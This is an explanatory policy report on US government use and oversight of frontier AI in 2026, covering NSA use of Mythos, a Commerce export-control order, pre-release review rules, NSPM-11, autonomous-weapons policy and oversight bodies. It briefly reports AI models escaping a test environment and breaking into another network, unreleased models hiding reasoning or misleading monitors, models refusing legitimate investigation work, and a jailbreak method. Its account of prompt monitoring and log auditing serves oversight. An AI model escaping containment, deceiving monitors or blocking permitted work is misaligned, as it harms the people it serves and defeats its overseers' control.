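The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In early June the Financial Times reported on its use in offensive operations, which involve breaking into other people's networks. In relaying that story, TechRepublic described the NSA as exploring offensive use, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described it as already under way and named China and Iran as possible targets. TechRepublic's version is safer to rely on because the evidence is one newspaper's account of secret work. Either way, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the reported use would not have crossed the company's two limits.

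*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) also relayed that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. They were there to adapt the model and support its use, and it is unclear whether they took part in active operations. If they adapted it extensively, the NSA's Mythos may have become a government-only version. The engineers would also see some of what the agency does with the model, whereas Anthropic can't see how agencies use Claude Gov. But they presumably can't repeat most of it to colleagues who lack clearances, so the company's leaders may not learn much.

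Miller (2026) reports in *US Intelligence Agencies Secure Contract with Anthropic AI Amid Controversy* that in May the administration resumed a classified contract that lets intelligence agencies use Mythos, but not on data about US citizens. This short article on an investment website is weak evidence for a secret contract. If the article is right, the agencies accepted a limit at least as strict as the surveillance ban that Hegseth had rejected three months earlier.

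The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, did not get full access to Mythos Preview until about the second week of June. The NSA had been using the model for about two months by then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House when it got full access.

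Officials also disagreed publicly about how powerful Mythos was. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said NSA Director Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ..." The Economist's defense editor later posted that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack their own organization's networks. An unnamed official, perhaps the same one, told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that finding a flaw that quickly is different from exploiting it. Even if Mythos only found flaws, the test explains why the NSA wanted the model and why other officials worried about who else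 had it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

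Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the department had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as five Democratic senators later explained in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

The department did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips to particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly. Under this letter, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's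 San Francisco headquarters could no longer use a model they might have helped build.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ.

- Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It had heard only verbal evidence of a method that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.
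- Amazon and other companies had warned the administration about jailbreaks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.
- Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, as Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* noted.
- In Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, unofficial sources claim that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and that Anthropic refused.

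The warning about jailbreaks is the best supported of these, because it fits Anthropic's own account and Amazon, which sells access to Claude, had little reason to invent a problem with it. But a ban on foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The ban would make more sense against a Chinese group that already had Mythos 5. The alleged refusal is harder to judge, because Anthropic's mention of verbal evidence shows that it had discussed the jailbreak with officials by that evening, but not whether they had asked it to act.

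Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out because of its feud with the Pentagon. Just Security reported this as speculation and said Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what threat it was addressing.

### Why the NSA lost access too

Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5, although the order concerned only foreign nationals. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. If so, part of the agency was using a model that Anthropic could shut down, unlike the copies of Claude Gov on isolated networks. Emil Michael had warned in March that the company might disable a model the military was using. That appears to have happened at the NSA, though because of another department's order and not because Anthropic chose to obstruct anyone.

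There may also have been an administrative reason. The official cited by The Economist's editor said the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Yet International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some American Glasswing partners kept Mythos Preview throughout. One of Defense One's two sources likewise thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. These accounts are compatible if the red teams had already moved to Mythos 5, but that is a guess.

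| Model | Users in early June | After the order | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members; agencies including the NSA and CISA | Outside the order; some partners kept it | None needed where access continued |
| Mythos 5 | A limited group, including parts of the NSA | Off for everyone | Selected partners from 26 June; controls lifted 30 June |
| Fable 5 | The general public | Off for everyone | 1 July |

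### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic left most of the negotiating to its co-founder Tom Brown, and Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) also lists government agencies among the recipients, so the NSA's analysts probably got the model back around then.

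Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to a letter described by DW.

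These terms gave the Commerce Department lasting influence over Anthropic's releases, including models it had not yet built. The condition "if circumstances change" is also very loose. If officials disliked a safeguard on Anthropic's next model, they could threaten to bring back the controls, and customers would know only that the release was late.

On the day of Lutnick's first letter, OpenAI offered a preview of its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, as the administration had requested. It planned wider access in the following weeks. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because its main competitor had just lost two products for two weeks.

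### What the June executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models, so that process did not yet exist when the Commerce Department acted. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) divides the work among several offices.

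| Office | Role in reviewing models |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury secretary, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design the voluntary framework |
| NSA director | Decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the test, the framework and the NSA director's decisions |
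| Commerce secretary, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Advises on the test and the framework |
| Congress | None |

A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public gets access after the partners. If the government had a model for 30 days and the partners then had it for another 60, agencies would have it three months before the public.

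The May draft gave the government 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had wanted 14. The same analysis notes that the draft did not list Commerce among the offices to consult. Commerce nevertheless affected Anthropic more that month than any office with a larger role in the order.

By early May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, already had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as well as older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order has an intelligence agency decide which models are covered.

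The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so early access can serve either purpose. A US official said that one aim of coordination before release was to let intelligence agencies "study and exploit the tools" before Russia and China knew of them. The remark appears in a May news story that survives as a repost, Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), and it predates the signed order. But the order does not restrict the government to using its access for safety testing. It leaves "use" to requirements that the government and developers agree on. If the NSA found a serious flaw in widely used software while testing a model, it could help the manufacturer fix the flaw, or it could keep the flaw secret for use against a foreign government, which would leave American hospitals running the same software vulnerable.

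The order also promotes defense by directing officials to help agencies, state governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The administration launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). The NSA helps run it, so more defenders should get some benefit from what the agency learns.

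By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, but export controls let the administration achieve something similar. A developer that declines the voluntary review has to consider whether the Commerce Department will send it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The framework that the White House kept private

White House staff presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders did not know which organizations could become trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could. People at the meetings also discussed open-source models, and Nvidia staff attended.

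The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures under negotiation as secret. They are known only in outline. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of someone with access leaking or stealing a model. The commitments in Lutnick's letter are the best public indication of what the government wants from a developer.

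Secrecy may also deter companies that were not briefed from volunteering for the review, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worried that the government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. A cybersecurity company that becomes a trusted partner can test its products against a new model weeks before its competitors, who may never learn why officials passed them over.

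### Lawmakers' criticism and the administration's case

In their letter of 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers in June, but objected that its standards were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" and that it had settled with Anthropic out of public view. They also argued that officials using export control powers delegated by Congress must keep it informed.

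They asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two of the questions were how a company could respond to a restriction or appeal it, and what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer to modify a model, even informally, under the threat of export controls. The second question concerns control over a model's behavior as well as access to it. An official who can demand a change in private can influence how a model answers hundreds of millions of people without anyone outside the conversation knowing why.

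The senators also argued on economic grounds that customers may turn to Chinese models if the government can withdraw American ones without notice. They pointed out that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though share prices can move for many reasons. Their more persuasive example is from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered the work.

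That break-in and a similar disclosure by Anthropic also led House members to write to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Congress had no formal role in the system it was asking about. The senators wanted a statute to set the rules. Anthropic had also called for one in June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process.

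The administration presents its approach as a way to improve security without slowing the industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes the defense of federal systems and critical infrastructure. In August an official told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration did not want "bureaucrats to define this space" when even experts could not predict where AI was going. A columnist for Semafor thought the framework was secret partly because it did not yet contain much.

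The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them. An AI startup founder warned of this in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But the government could hide the questions and still publish who makes the decision, on what grounds and how a company can appeal. The official's argument against bureaucrats also fits badly with what happened in June, when one department took a product away from users around the world and then negotiated its return in private. Published rules would have given officials less discretion.

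### Models that the companies keep for themselves

Early access matters most when the privileged model is far ahead of the public one or stays ahead for a long time. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6.

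By November the gap was apparently much wider. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The sources were anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

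Many employees doubted that these models could ever be safe to release. In internal tests the models had been hard to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it. People inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

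A company can also release a model while holding back its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, at first giving only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Suppose an agency gets a new model 30 days before the public and uses it to find a flaw in a common brand of router. Once everyone has the model, the manufacturer's engineers can find the same flaw and fix it, so the agency's advantage lasts a month or two. If the developer never releases the model, the flaw may go unfixed for years, and outside experts can't test the model to learn what the agency can do. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may still be the right decision, but it makes the few people who can use it more powerful relative to everyone else.

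Those people may all be company employees. The executive order ties the timing of the government's access to a planned release, so a developer with no plan to release a model can keep it indefinitely without reaching the 30-day window. An agency that wanted the model would have to negotiate for it separately or find a way to compel the company to provide it. There is no public evidence that any agency has used the models Mills described.

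## Who inside government can check classified AI use

Developers usually cannot see how agencies use a model on a classified network, so only other officials, or legislators, judges and auditors who are given access, can check for misuse. From October 2024 to June 2026, the agencies also had rules written specifically for AI in national security. President Trump then rescinded them and ordered replacements, which do not appear to be public.

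### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

The rules began with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden signed on 24 October of that year. The details were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI that formed part of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks, and it prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to:

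- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
- detect people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
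- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons

Most of these bans had a qualification. For example, an agency could not track protest organizers solely because they protested, but if it also suspected them of taking foreign money, it could have argued that the word "solely" allowed the tracking. It would then probably have had to treat the tracking as a high-impact use.

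The framework defined a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. It presumed that several activities were high-impact, including labeling someone a suspected terrorist, using biometrics to track people in real time for military or police action, and running malware that rewrites its own code without human oversight.

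An intelligence agency that wanted a model to identify possible terrorists from travel and phone records, for example, first had to write a risk assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the ways the system could fail. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was supposed to drop the idea. Otherwise it had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have people who had not built it evaluate it. It also had to train operators not to trust the output too readily, decide who was accountable for each decision, and monitor the system after launch.

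Each agency's chief AI officer oversaw this process and was the only person in the agency who could waive any of the steps. Waivers lasted up to a year and were renewable. The officer had to justify each one in writing, for example by finding that a step would unacceptably impede critical operations, and had to tell the agency head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, and departments had to publish the number of waivers. Civil liberties officers were to report on misuse, in unclassified form as far as possible.

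Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents regulated sensitive uses more than they banned them, and were written to avoid slowing the technology race with China. Everyone who enforced the rules worked for the president, and no outside body had to approve anything. A chief AI officer who wanted to stop a project might have had to overrule their own boss's priorities.

The framework also fitted general-purpose models badly because it sorted AI by use. An agency can assess a face-matching system in advance because the system has only one use. But an analyst can use the same chat model to summarize a cable and then to rank terrorism suspects, and the agency won't have assessed the second use unless someone foresaw it.

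### What replaced the 2024 rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of the 2024 memorandum, so it almost certainly lapsed too. The framework's risk-management steps became mandatory only in April 2025, 180 days after it appeared, so they applied for less than 14 months. Little is public about how closely agencies followed them.

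NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September), along with a classified annex. The policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also require chief AI officers and risk management for high-impact uses, so much of the 2024 structure could return under another name. But no text of the policy appears to have become public by early December.

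| 2024 rule | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Nine prohibited uses | Rescinded as a list; the Constitution and statutes still forbid some of them, and NSPM-11 bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses and risk assessments | Rescinded; replacement due by 3 September, no public text known |
| Chief AI officers | The posts continue under other laws and policies, without the framework's specific duties |
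| Waivers of safeguards | Lapsed together with the safeguards |
| Inventories and reports | Rescinded; the new policy is supposed to set reporting requirements, and older privacy laws still require some reports |

Some of the lost bans, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing speech, made little difference because they covered conduct that was already illegal. The rules that went further than existing law matter more, such as the one requiring rigorous testing before a model estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. Written assessments also matter more, because they give auditors a starting point.

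In place of these procedures, NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as preserving clear lines of accountability. This arrangement makes clear whom to blame once misuse is discovered, but it does less to reveal misuse, since the accountable commander may be the person who ordered it.

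NSPM-11 also weakens suppliers' ability to check how agencies use AI. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it can use its own classifiers to block requests on classified networks. The government's approval of those classifiers may resolve the conflict, but the oversight section of OpenAI's contract, which might explain this, is redacted.

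NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who wants to keep such a supplier needs a waiver, which can last at most a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. This is the only waiver NSPM-11 describes, whereas in 2024 an agency needed a waiver to skip a safeguard.

### Who can waive or rewrite the autonomous weapons directive

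Weapons were always covered by a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than it sounds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a congressional researcher who explains that a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

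Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One of them, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic over the use of Claude in autonomous weapons. The weapon needs a second review before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition in Michael's place. The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, and that it will stop or get an operator's input before continuing if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area.

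Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including missiles that home in on targets an operator has chosen and supervised systems that shoot down missiles or drones approaching a base or ship. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons.

That last exclusion matters most for frontier models. Suppose a model analyzes drone footage and ranks 40 buildings as targets, and an officer approves the top ten in three minutes. The officer must still obey the law of war, but on the most natural reading nobody has to submit the arrangement for senior review, because the model is not itself a weapon and the bombs hit only what a person selected. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. This is true of planning tools like this one, but the directive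 does require rigorous testing of AI inside weapons.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. Congress cannot block a waiver, but the defense law for 2026 requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days, giving its reasons, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver will last. A weapon could be in combat for most of a month before any legislator learned that it had skipped the review.

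Hegseth can also rewrite the directive. NSPM-11 required him to update it by 3 September and review it every year, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change and report to them annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes keeping the directive's basic definitions but tightening them, since people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

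### Congress, inspectors general and the privacy board

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Committee members can read secret reports and question agency heads in private, which is how Senator Warner heard about Mythos breaking into classified systems. People later disputed whether he had understood correctly, which shows how much members depend on what they are told. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

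The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write most of its AI law. Like the intelligence committees, they cannot order an analyst to close a program. They can withhold money, delay nominations or change the law, but these steps all take time and most need votes in both chambers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. Hegseth's unexplained notices about the Anthropic designation suggest that the new notices about autonomous weapons could also give little explanation.

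Inspectors general are internal auditors who can demand records and interview staff. Those for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have the clearances to read classified prompts and logs. They can recommend that an agency stop a practice but cannot order it to. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence or operational plans if he thinks national security requires it, though Congress must then receive notice.

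In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon inspector general's office still published a critical report in December 2025 on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, though he had declined to be interviewed. The office could therefore investigate classified AI use, but whoever leads the inquiry knows that the president may fire them.

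The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in a worse state. Congress designed it as a five-member independent agency that can examine secret counterterrorism programs and explain them to the public. It never had the power to stop those programs, and an AI system used only against foreign hackers could fall outside its mandate. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Without a quorum, the board cannot start new oversight projects or issue reports in its own name.

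### Courts and public records law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can stop some classified uses of AI. Its 11 federal judges work in secret and usually hear only the government's side, but they can refuse a request for surveillance or demand changes to the rules for keeping and searching intercepted messages. If the NSA wanted to use a model to search messages covered by those rules, the judges could ask how it would keep the model from pulling up Americans' conversations, but they depend on the agency to tell them about the model.

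The court's jurisdiction depends mainly on how an agency obtained its data. The court does not normally review location records bought from a broker, or most of what the NSA collects abroad without using its special statutory powers, regardless of which AI model later analyzes the data. Its judges keep their life tenure as federal judges, so they are better protected than the privacy board's members from dismissals like those of 2025.

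Ordinary federal courts can also order the government to stop using AI in a particular way, but someone has to sue and show a concrete injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A traveler whom a model wrongly flags as a suspect may never learn why officers keep questioning them. Even if the traveler finds out and sues, the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

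The AI rules would not help such a traveler much, because both the 2024 framework and NSPM-11 state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The traveler would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. Suppliers can get into court more easily, because a company knows when it has lost a contract. This helps explain why the public learned so much about Claude Gov from a procurement dispute and nothing from anyone whom officials had investigated using Claude.

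The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses. It cannot stop an agency's use of AI, and agencies can withhold properly classified material. The act is more useful for finding out what the government bought than how it was used. The Intercept's lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of contracts, but the prompts and answers from a classified system would be much harder to obtain.

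### No public audit of classified use

No committee, inspector general, court or board is known to have published an audit of how officials use a frontier model on a classified network, though a secret audit may exist. The audit the Pentagon announced during its dispute with Anthropic was meant to find tampering by the company, not misuse by officials.

The defense law for 2026 requires assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems, covering performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The department has until June 2027 to design the assessments and until January 2028 to carry them out. Claude was in use on the Pentagon's networks from 2024 to 2026, a period that ends before the first assessment is due.

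The law also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The threshold makes the work manageable, but it doesn't account for how much harm users could do with a system. A model that 60 NSA hackers use to break into foreign networks would be exempt, while one that helps 5,000 clerks reconcile supply records would need an assessment.

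Another provision requires the department to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including ways to prevent misuse. The deadline was 1 April 2026, but by the end of June there was no public sign that the department had set it up. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months.

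### The bills of 2026

Most of the serious proposals are in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

The Senate text would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by changing a directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records would help an investigator learn why a strike hit the wrong building. The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

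It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these systems work against realistic opponents. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress sets the final budget, but if it approved this cut, the office could hardly take on a large new category of tests.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon's judgment. It requires the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

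According to Liang, the Senate text focuses less on domestic surveillance than the separate bills by other Democrats. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced one, and Mark Kelly introduced another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee adopted parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left out that ban.

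The AI section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists no rule on the limits a supplier may write into its contract, so the bill would probably not resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Elsewhere, the summary includes a study by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, of protections for Pentagon whistleblowers. The bill also promotes the use of AI agents across the Pentagon "at scale and speed".

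None of this was law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the Senate bill by its number, S. 4784. Even if both chambers agree on a final text, negotiators could replace the Senate's detailed rules with the House's more deferential ones.

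### Whether existing oversight is enough

One argument for relying on existing oversight is that existing law already covers AI use. An official who is barred from spying on a journalist is also barred from using a model to do it, and NSPM-11 requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy laws. Another argument is that the committees and inspectors general already have clearances and know the agencies they oversee, while new layers of approval would take time that troops may not have. NSPM-11 attributes slow adoption to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in the directives that Trump issued in June.

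A model can also be easier to audit than a person. An analyst may look through a file and draw a conclusion without writing anything down, whereas a model's operator can log every question and answer. An inspector general who suspected that someone was investigating a senator could search the logs for the senator's name and might have an answer in an afternoon.

Critics doubt that the general promises mean much. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

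A practical problem is that existing oversight was built for work that groups of people did slowly. Compiling files on 10,000 citizens once needed many analysts, any of whom might have complained to an inspector general. With a capable model, a few people could do it in days, before a 30-day notice would be due and long before an annual report.

Auditing a random sample of logs would not fill the gap. Suppose a classified system handles 2 million prompts a month and auditors read 2,000 of them. If 200 of the prompts are improper, the auditors have only about an 18% chance of seeing one. Having another model scan every prompt would work much better, and Claude Gov's monitor already gave each prompt a risk score. But scanning works only if someone independent of the users reads the results, and no public rule requires such a review.

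The inspectors general and committees have the legal authority to examine most classified AI use, as defenders of existing oversight argue, but critics are probably right that they would not know where to look. The incident repository in the Senate bill would help with accidents, since it would collect system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It might never record a case in which a model compiled files on journalists exactly as an official had asked, because the model would not have failed.

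## Israel, France and open-weight models: other divisions of control

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency that intercepts communications much as the NSA does, because of how the unit was using them. No AI supplier is publicly known to have done this to an American agency. France runs a French company's models on the state's own machines, and some armed forces use models whose weights anyone can download. Each of these arrangements divides the four powers differently from the American contracts.

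| Power | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Mistral and the French ministry | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting behavior | Microsoft's engineers, working to the unit's needs | Mistral before delivery; the ministry's rights afterward are unclear | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Granting access | Microsoft | The ministry | Nobody, once the weights are public |
| Observing use | The unit; Microsoft saw only its own business records | The ministry | Whoever runs the copy |
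| Stopping use | Microsoft, though the unit could move its data | The ministry; Mistral can withhold new versions | Whoever runs the copy |

### What Microsoft knew about Unit 8200

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, who then led the unit, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The magazine investigated with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, using leaked documents and 11 sources. Microsoft engineers helped build a segregated area of the company's Azure cloud for the unit. This let the unit store the phone calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects whose calls its own servers could hold.

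By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is not clear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its cloud archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about the surveillance.

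This dispute was mainly about stored recordings, not a language model. But Microsoft also runs the cloud through which American intelligence agencies use OpenAI's models, so how much it could see matters for those agencies too.

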